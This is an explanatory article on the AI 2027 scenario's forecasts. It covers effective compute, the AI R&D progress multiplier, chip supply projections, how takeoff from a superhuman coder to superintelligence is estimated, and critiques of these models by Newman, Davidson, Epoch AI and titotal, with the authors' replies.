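# Effective compute and the AI R&D progress multiplier in the AI 2027 forecasts

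## What do effective compute and the progress multiplier mean, and how much computing power did AI 2027 expect?

AI 2027 is a scenario for how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 up to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains models called Agent-0 to Agent-4 and uses them for AI research, so progress speeds up as the models improve. It has two endings, a race and a slowdown. At publication, Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

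Most of the numbers come from three supplements. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects how many AI chips the world will make, who will use them and for what. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it will take to get from that milestone to superintelligence.

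A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than its company's best engineer. To meet the definition, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The tasks include building and running experiments but not choosing which experiments to run. To forecast when the SC will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic rely heavily on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded on average 80% of the time at tasks that take skilled humans that long. In the scenario, the SC arrives in March 2027.

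### Effective compute

AI models improve because companies train them with more computation, and also because researchers find algorithms and data that get more out of each unit of computation. Effective compute combines both in one number:

E = C × A

Here C is physical compute, counted in FLOP (single additions or multiplications), and A is the efficiency of algorithms relative to a base year. If new algorithms need a tenth of the computation that the base year's algorithms needed for the same result, A is 10, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same idea of software progress, as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

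The definition is clear enough for results that older algorithms could also have reached with more chips, but less clear for results they could not have reached. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the compute saved when 2025 algorithms reproduce a 2015 result may be much smaller than the extra compute 2015 algorithms would need to match a 2025 model. For some abilities, no amount might be enough. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked forecasters how likely it was that AI progress, measured as growth in effective compute, would accelerate threefold before 2029. The written rationales suggested that some participants had understood the terms differently.

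None of the three supplements gives a year-by-year series for E, so readers have to calculate it as the product of A and C. Dean projects only C, and the AI R&D progress multiplier speeds up the growth of A.

### The AI R&D progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by imagining the same company with and without AI help in its algorithmic research. Neither version may scale up its compute by more than about 1%. If the company without AI needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the company with AI makes in one, the multiplier is N. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

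The comparison counts the whole research process, including the days spent waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that makes coding 100 times faster produces a multiplier far below 100. The company without AI may still use models in what AI 2027 calls a static role, such as generating synthetic training data or serving as the subjects of experiments. Its imaginary human staff grows along OpenBrain's historical trend, regardless of how many people the real company employs. AI 2027 fixes the staff this way because a company could otherwise raise its multiplier by firing researchers.

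The multiplier is also a relative speed. In a hypothetical example from AI 2027, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year under human research. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but the halving might stop after five to ten rounds, because the AIs would reach within weeks the diminishing returns and physical limits that humans would have reached after five to ten years.

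### From a multiplier to total progress

If compute grows 3.4x a year (Dean's figure for the leading company) and algorithms improve 3x a year without AI help (a round number assumed for this example), effective compute grows 3.4 × 3, or about 10x, a year. With a progress multiplier of m, m years of algorithmic progress happen in one year, so algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to the power m while compute still grows 3.4x.

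| Multiplier | Yearly growth of A | Yearly growth of E | Years of ordinary progress per year | (1 + m)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 10x | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5.2x | 18x | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 243x | 830x | 2.9 | 3 |

Ordinary progress multiplies E by 10 each year. Because these factors compound, three ordinary years would multiply E by 1,000, so a year of 830x growth equals slightly less than three ordinary years. In logarithms, the contributions of C and A add, and the multiplier m speeds up only the contribution of A. If algorithms supply a share s of ordinary progress, total progress speeds up by a factor of (1 − s) + s × m, which is (1 + m)/2 when s is one half.

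Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a share of one half for 2024. Lifland raised it to 55% in a May 2025 update, which would make the total speedup 3.2 instead of 3 for a multiplier of 5. When the multiplier m is large, the 1 makes little difference and the total is close to m/2. Kokotajlo and Lifland use m/2 to convert a survey answer about overall progress into one about software. Their takeoff forecast also holds training compute fixed, so hardware growth contributes nothing and progress runs at m/2 times the ordinary pace even when m is small.

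The assumed 3x a year for A is on the low side if algorithms supply half of progress, because A must then grow as fast as training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth trend for frontier training runs at 4x to 5x a year, with little data on closed models after early 2025. The choice of base rate affects E far more than the total speedup. With a multiplier of 5 and compute still growing 3.4x a year, raising the base rate for algorithms from 2x to 4x raises yearly growth in E from about 110x to about 3,500x, but raises the total speedup only from 2.4 to 3.1.

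### How the compute forecast is built

Dean counts hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the quantity of AI chips that matches the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. He multiplies three yearly growth rates to make his forecast.

Chip efficiency, meaning performance per unit of chip area, grows 1.35x a year, in line with the historical trend. Dean checked this against Rubin, the Nvidia generation due after Blackwell. He expected a Rubin chip to deliver six times the H100's performance on 2.4 times the area, an efficiency gain of 2.5x over three years, which matches the trend.

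In the forecast, chip production grows 1.65x a year. The bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Dean expected raw capacity in both to double each year, but reduced that growth by a factor of 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. The supply of silicon wafers was not a constraint, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. After 2027, wafer supply would start to limit chip production, slowing its growth to around 1.25x a year.

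Together, these rates would increase the world's stock about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Dean expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow about 1.5x a year, from roughly 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later. The company's compute would therefore grow about 3.4x a year, or 40x over the three years.

The sizes of the training runs follow from these totals. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Agent-0 takes 10²⁷ and finishes in May 2025, Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ and finishes in February 2026, and Agent-2 reaches 2 × 10²⁸, a thousand times GPT-4, in March 2027. The Agent-1 figure starts from 9% of 18 million H100e, with 40% of that share going to training, or about 650,000 H100e. Running these for eight months at 30% of peak performance gives roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Agent-3 and Agent-4 add only 10²⁸ each,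 as further training of the large model from 2026. Physical training compute therefore only doubles during the rest of 2027, so nearly all the acceleration in the story's decisive months has to come from A.

What does the company do with the rest of its chips? Dean gives the following split.

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
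| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AIs as researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The jump in experiments follows from the multiplier. Once AIs do the research labour, ideas and code become plentiful, and the chips to test them on become scarce. The share of compute spent on running AI researchers stops at 6% for the same reason, because additional AI researchers would have to wait for the same experiments.

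Dean stated his confidence in each section. He called the production and distribution estimates, which include the 3.4x, "uncertain but informed", and the table's split of uses, which includes the 35%, "a best guess not an informed forecast". He also described the sections on AI researchers and on industry figures such as revenue and power as informed, but his summary adds that both depend heavily on the rapid progress the scenario assumes.

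### The forecast against actual compute

The forecast for total hardware has held up well and may have been slightly low. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running in data centres. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, while Dean had projected that it would slightly more than double.

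Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has the newest estimates for individual companies. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Google DeepMind about 1.58 million. Dean's shares imply about 1.6 million for the leading company around that time. His starting figure for OpenAI was too high, at 460,000 for the end of 2024 compared with Epoch's 386,000, but faster growth made up the difference. OpenAI's compute grew about 17x over two years, while 3.4x a year would have given less than 12x. In May, Epoch AI expected compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold again in 2026. That would bring OpenAI to around 7 million H100e by the end of the year, which is Dean's average for the leading company in the first quarter of 2027.

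The split of compute between uses looks weaker, as its label indicated. Dean estimated that the leading company would use 30% of its compute to serve customers in 2025, while Epoch AI finds that inference took about half of OpenAI's. Epoch also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. For 2024, Dean gave training runs ten times as much compute as experiments. The two sets of categories do not match exactly, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. If experiments already took a large share in 2024, a company has less room to speed up research by moving chips to them than Dean's projected rise from 4% to 35% suggests.

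Training runs are the other weak spot, and they matter more for effective compute than chip totals do, because C in the formula is the compute used to train a model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by AI Futures Project, judged compute growth mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In the scenario, Agent-1 should have been finishing by the time of the assessment, with a training run four times the size of Agent-0's. The assessment stressed that its guess was extremely uncertain, since companies no longer disclose such figures.

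Some readers doubted the hardware schedule. Dean expected Rubin chips to enter mass production in late 2026, and noted that he had not yet included the details Nvidia announced at its 2025 GTC conference. One reader objected that no company would train on Rubin before late 2026, and probably not until well into 2027. The largest training systems would then stay at Blackwell scale for some months, below the smooth curve in Dean's chart. Dean replied that he also expected Rubin to come into use in early 2027. Both put Rubin's gain over Blackwell at about 2x and the largest models of late 2026 at around 10²⁸ FLOP, so they still disagreed only about timing, by a matter of months.

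## Where do the multiplier's values come from, and how do they produce superintelligence in about a year?

The scenario relies almost entirely on the multiplier to get from the superhuman coder of March 2027 to the superintelligence of December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland use two further milestones to divide this period into three gaps.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the company's best AI researcher, including choosing experiments, and meets the same standard for speed and number of copies as the superhuman coder. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) matches the SAR's speed and number of copies but exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. The gap is a ratio, so if the best researcher's work is worth 3 times the median researcher's, the SIAR's is worth 9 times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence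 (ASI) meets a similar standard in every cognitive task, but is compared with the professionals of a whole field instead of one company.

For each gap, AI 2027 estimates the multiplier at both ends and the human-only time, which is how long humans would need to cross the gap without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median and 80% interval) |
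|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 |
| SAR | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| SIAR | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| ASI | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median forecast for ASI is April 2028, four months later than in the AI 2027 story. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

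The other supplements use somewhat different multipliers. The timelines supplement gives 5.5 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder, and Dean's compute supplement gives quarterly averages of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for 2027.

### The superhuman coder's 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make writing code about 100 times faster. People would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much more research the company could do with the same chips if coding took almost no time.

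The largest effect is flexible prioritisation, at 1.5x to 3x. Today, a team given all the company's chips instead of a fifth would move only about 1.5x faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding it could move about 5x faster, so concentrating chips on the best project becomes worthwhile. Smaller experiments and fewer wasted runs each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments contribute 1.1 to 1.5. Identical AI copies share blind spots, which multiplies the result by 0.8 to 1. The product of the five factors is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. AI 2027 rounds this to 5 and calls it "just a guess".

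### The superhuman AI researcher's 25

Extending the same list of factors to the SAR gave 417, which the authors rejected as too high. They acknowledged that this result was also a reason to lower the superhuman coder's figure. They settled on 25 for the SAR because two other methods gave 26 and 24.

The method that gave 26 starts from the company's existing staff and changes one thing at a time.

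| Change | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30x faster on the same chips | 7 | 30 × 22%, from polls on scarce compute |
| 30x as many researchers | 3 | The authors' estimate |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | Survey of 8 researchers |
| Copies share blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | The authors' guess |

The 22% adjusts for compute, since researchers who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own time. In an informal Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median answer was between 1.2x and 2x. The calculation needs the slowdown from having less compute, which comes from a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute. AI 2027 lowers this to 40%, since work at the frontier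 needs more compute, and extrapolates to a thirtieth. Its formula, 0.4 to the power log₁₀(30), actually gives 26%, so the first factor should be nearly 8. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 40%.

A different estimate of how compute affects research speed changes the result much more. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. If the same relationship holds when compute is cut, a programme with a thirtieth of the compute would run at 9% of its normal speed. The first factor would then fall from 7 to 2.8, and the SAR's multiplier from 26 to about 10.

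The figure of 24 came from a more direct question. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies to imagine 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the speedup in overall AI progress ranged from 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because every SAR matches the best researcher.

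The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, since both include the same 2.5. That number is based on estimates from eight of the authors' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25x faster than one staffed by its median researchers. The authors assumed that a real company is halfway between the two, so they took the square root. The five interviewees also estimated each source of speedup separately, and those answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. People may well overestimate when they build a total from separate factors, and the authors arrived at the superhuman coder's 5 that way.

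### The 250 and the 2,000

The same eight people estimated the gap in research taste alone (skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results) between a company of the best researchers and a company of median researchers at 3.25x. The SIAR is defined as two such gaps above the SAR, so its multiplier is 25 × 3.25², or about 264, which AI 2027 rounds to 250. AI 2027 estimates that ASI is another 1.25 jumps above the SIAR, where one jump is the distance from SAR to SIAR. That would multiply progress by about another 18, but AI 2027 uses 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives ASI a multiplier of 2,000.

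Both values assume that improvements in taste help about as much beyond the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the returns show no sign of flattening among the best human researchers, and that it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the top of the human range.

### The human-only times

For the gap from SC to SAR, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR, or nearly one. Otherwise, humans might only have to build new training environments, which would take about two years if these need no extra compute and about five if they do, or they might have to solve an open scientific problem, which would also take about five years.

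The later gaps follow from a rule of diminishing returns, under which each doubling of total research to date improves AI researchers by the same factor. AI 2027 assumes 10 years' worth of research up to an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and 5 more up to the SAR. Those 5 years multiply total research by 1.5. The jump from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so total research must grow by 1.5², from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. The jump from SIAR to ASI is 1.5 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. Applying the same rule to the median estimates gives about 80 years for that last gap, and the full simulation gives 95.

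The 5 years are an intuitive estimate. If the estimate were 10 years, the jump from SAR to SIAR would take 60 human-only years instead of 19. The estimate also determines r, the number of times the value of AI research labour doubles for each doubling of total research. AI 2027 assumes that a 1.5x increase in research (0.58 doublings) produces a 5x improvement (2.3 doublings), so r is about 4. With 10 years, r would be 2.3.

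### From 118 years to ten months

The multiplier rises during each gap, because AIs improve gradually between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume exponential growth: once a fraction f of the human-only work is done, the multiplier is a × (b/a)^f, where a is its value at the start of the gap and b its value at the end. Each piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that moment. Adding up all the pieces of a gap of X human-only years gives the calendar time:

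T = X × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

| Gap | X (years) | a to b | T (years) | Published median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The published median for the first gap is lower because it includes the 15% chance of no gap. The three calculated times add up to about ten months. The published median for the whole takeoff is closer to a year because each gap has a few very slow outcomes that raise the total.

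If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same 118 years of human-only work would take about 24 years. The rise in the multiplier therefore matters more than its starting value. The last gap needs 24 times as much human-only work as the first, but it begins with a multiplier 50 times as high, so it takes less than half as long.

"Takeoff Forecast" lists two omissions, which it attributes to lack of time. Its simulation varies the human-only times but treats every multiplier as certain, and it leaves out growth in compute for training and experiments. More compute would shorten the takeoff. Errors in the multipliers could shorten or lengthen it, and halving them all would double every calendar time. If the SAR's multiplier is 10, as the Gemini researcher's guess implies, and the two later values shrink in proportion, the total is 1.7 years. Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch were also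 more cautious about the speedup. They expected the gap from SAR to SIAR to need only 11.5 human-only years but to take a full calendar year, which implies an average multiplier of around 12, compared with more than 60 from the paper's own figures.

### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that stays slow limits the speedup of the whole. If 1% of the work continues at its old pace, the whole can go at most 100 times faster. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman argued that a 2,000x speedup requires AI to accelerate practically every detail of AI development, from cleaning data to designing evaluations.

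Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. In their example, running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments, because each one would provide more information. Newman replied that AI development consists of many different activities, and better choices in one cannot make up for delays in all the others.

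Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind by arguing that the milestones refer to an AI's weakest relevant skill, so an SAR must be able to do whatever task would otherwise hold research up. Even if it only matched humans at that task, it would do it 30 times faster. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He added that milestones defined this broadly might take longer to reach.

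Greenblatt's answer works for the SAR and beyond, but less well for the superhuman coder, which covers only engineering. Newman later pointed out in *When Decades Become Days* that automating 80% of an engineer's work would not make research five times faster, because progress also depends on chips and data. Greenblatt thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a slower takeoff.

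### Compute for experiments

AIs that think 30 times faster still share the same chips, so the larger multipliers require them to learn far more from each experiment. Greenblatt thought better taste and flawless implementation could plausibly produce a gain of over 100x. But Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiments and data, and that any software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

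Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that, in a standard economic formula where labour and compute are moderately poor substitutes, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If the multiplier were capped at 30, AI 2027's 118 human-only years would take a little over four years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their multipliers already account for limited compute, as the 22% does. They also cite the 6.25x survey result, which compares researchers with the same compute budget, and the very high salaries AI companies pay their best people.

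Much of the dispute concerns r. Progress on fixed chips accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2, compared with the authors' estimate of 4. One of his reasons for a low figure is that researchers' hardware has grown enormously in recent years, so they may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale. Fixed hardware would offer no new scales. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. He doubles the figure to allow for new abilities, but they think that is not enough. They give the example of chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs.

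The forecast depends heavily on r. If r is 1.2 and the other assumptions stay the same, the gap between SAR and SIAR grows from 19 human-only years to about 200, and from 0.3 calendar years to about 3.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, went further than Davidson and made algorithmic progress depend on experiment compute alone. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They explicitly assume that a software-only explosion can't happen, so this result is not evidence against AI 2027's takeoff. When an appendix adds human labour to the model, the slowdown shrinks only from 50% to about 45%. The values they use there for OpenAI imply returns to labour alone of about 0.64, which is too low for AI labour running on a fixed stock of chips to keep progress accelerating.

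In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. An elasticity of substitution above 1 means that labour can readily replace compute, and their basic model gave 2.58. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from no substitution. The data are not enough to determine which model is right. For every company and year, they estimated research compute as a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024.

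The evidence was still mixed when Chan, Winter and colleagues reviewed it in September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They took their values for r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would take about a year and a half to reach ten times today's pace if r stayed at the central values and nothing else slowed progress. In AI 2027, the pace of research rises tenfold between SAR and SIAR in under four months, from a starting point already 25 times faster than human research.

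*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that Davidson and AI 2027 disagree about. Efficiency is how much research AIs produce per unit of compute on tasks they can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. In this model, an explosion needs returns above 1 on both. Rapid gains in capability cannot make up for slow gains in efficiency, because they spread the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. If the model is right, AI 2027's high r may fairly describe gains in capability but still overstate how fast research on fixed chips can accelerate. The model leaves out the compute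 that experiments need, and a bottleneck there would make an explosion even less likely.

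## How much does the multiplier bring forward the superhuman coder, and what did critics find?

The multiplier also affects when the superhuman coder arrives, because weaker AIs already speed up some research. Lifland and Jurkovic call this effect "intermediate speedups". They first estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separate the AIs of early 2025 from a superhuman coder. They then calculate how quickly a company makes that progress as its multiplier rises.

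### Two ways to measure the distance

The first method, time horizon extension, extrapolates METR's time horizon trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real tasks, but raised the figure because METR's test tasks are tidier than real work and METR did not time the best experts. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months.

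Both assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling time of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years (20,000 hours) takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months at a steady rate. The method adds 4 months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

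The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks built by METR. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AIs will score 1.5 on it, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best AI scored about 0.6 when they made the forecast. They then add up the gaps between an AI that scores 1.5 and a superhuman coder.

| Gap after RE-Bench (median months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
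|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take humans about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Most of these medians are judgements with very wide ranges. For example, Lifland estimated 6 months for working without tests, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months that he got by multiplying three guessed ranges. He still trusted this gap-by-gap method more than the simpler one because it makes the gaps explicit.

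These were the forecasts for the SC's arrival in April 2025, with 80% intervals:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

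The overall view adjusts for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. All three of its medians are later than the scenario's March 2027.

### What speeds up the forecast

In the simulation, the multiplier starts at about 1.1. It reaches a median of 8.5 at the SC in Lifland's version and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. It rises exponentially with the share of the distance covered, as in the takeoff forecast. For a multiplier of m, the total pace is again (1 + m)/2. If the distance is P months and the multiplier rises from a to b, the calendar time is:

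T = 2P × [1 − ln((1 + b)/(1 + a)) / ln(b/a)]

With Lifland's values, T is 0.52P, so the multiplier cuts the wait almost in half. With Jurkovic's final value of 5.5, T is 0.60P. The final value makes only a modest difference because most of the wait passes while the multiplier is still low.

The time-horizon curve may also accelerate for a reason unrelated to AIs doing research. Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. They argued that an AI able to do a one-month project needs few extra skills to do a two-month one. Both gave 10% to growth that slows down and the rest to exponential growth.

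Applying the formula to Lifland's median values for time horizon extension shows how the two effects combine:

| Months until the SC | Multiplier off | Multiplier on |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential horizon growth | 77 | 40 |
| Superexponential horizon growth | 41 | 21 |

This calculation leaves out internal models' small lead and the slowdown in compute and hiring that the supplement assumes from about 2028. Lifland's actual median for this method, August 2027, or 28 months after publication, falls between the two results that include the multiplier. Either effect alone shortens the slowest case by about three years.

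The supplement's appendix charts the forecasts with each effect switched off. Lifland concluded that the shape of the curve matters much more for the time horizon extension model than for benchmarks-and-gaps, while the multiplier matters for both. People who reran his benchmarks-and-gaps model without the multiplier got different delays. One reader's median moved from the original December 2028 to March 2031, a little over two years later. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, found a delay of four years.

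### Titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, based on its code as well as its text. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Another reader had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

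Titotal also asked what could cause such rapid growth near the end. On the median curve, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 years of human work in about five weeks, before any speedup from AI research. Compute, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

titotal found little evidence for the 10%, which had no error range even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The name "exponential" was also misleading, because the multiplier makes that case faster than exponential in calendar time.

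The model had little validation against past data. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. The data therefore could not show which curve was right, and adding more parameters would make this problem worse.

titotal checked the intermediate speedups by running the model backwards. With Jurkovic's median values, the total pace of progress in 2022 was around 0.6 times the 2024 pace, so progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster than it would be without them. The mismatch for algorithms alone is even larger, because the 66% also includes compute, which the model holds at a steady pace. The multiplier fell well below 1 in the backwards run, which would mean that AI had been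 slowing research down.

Setting the present multiplier to 1.1 did not solve this, because the formula also determines the values before 2025. titotal calculated that for the multiplier to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, it would have to be just 1.17 at the SC, which would remove nearly all of the speedup.

Titotal found further problems in benchmarks-and-gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. A widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trajectory also did not come from the timelines model, and its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling instead of 10%.

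### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo responded within days and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model well and that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They also agreed that one argument for superexponential growth was wrong. They had argued that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this would make the underlying trend slower, not faster.

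The forecasters had not looked closely at the section on intermediate speedups. They said that it mostly concerned the original version of the model and that the size of the speedup seemed reasonable. They also said at first that the critique would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later withdrew that claim.

In its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), AI Futures Project argued that doubling times on the superexponential curve depend on how capable AIs already are. An AI with a horizon of nanoseconds should therefore start with a much longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but the 45-month limit still strongly affects the forecast that starts from a 15-minute horizon. Raising the required horizon from Jurkovic's 1.5 months to Lifland's 10 years adds only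 about 8 months of work at the 2024 pace under superexponential growth, compared with 28 under exponential growth.

They also said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. They argued that progress on very long tasks should come faster because those tasks rely on the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes. These arguments support an eventual acceleration better than they support a steady 10% reduction per doubling from 2025 onwards. Lifland's estimates of how difficulty changes implied reductions of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

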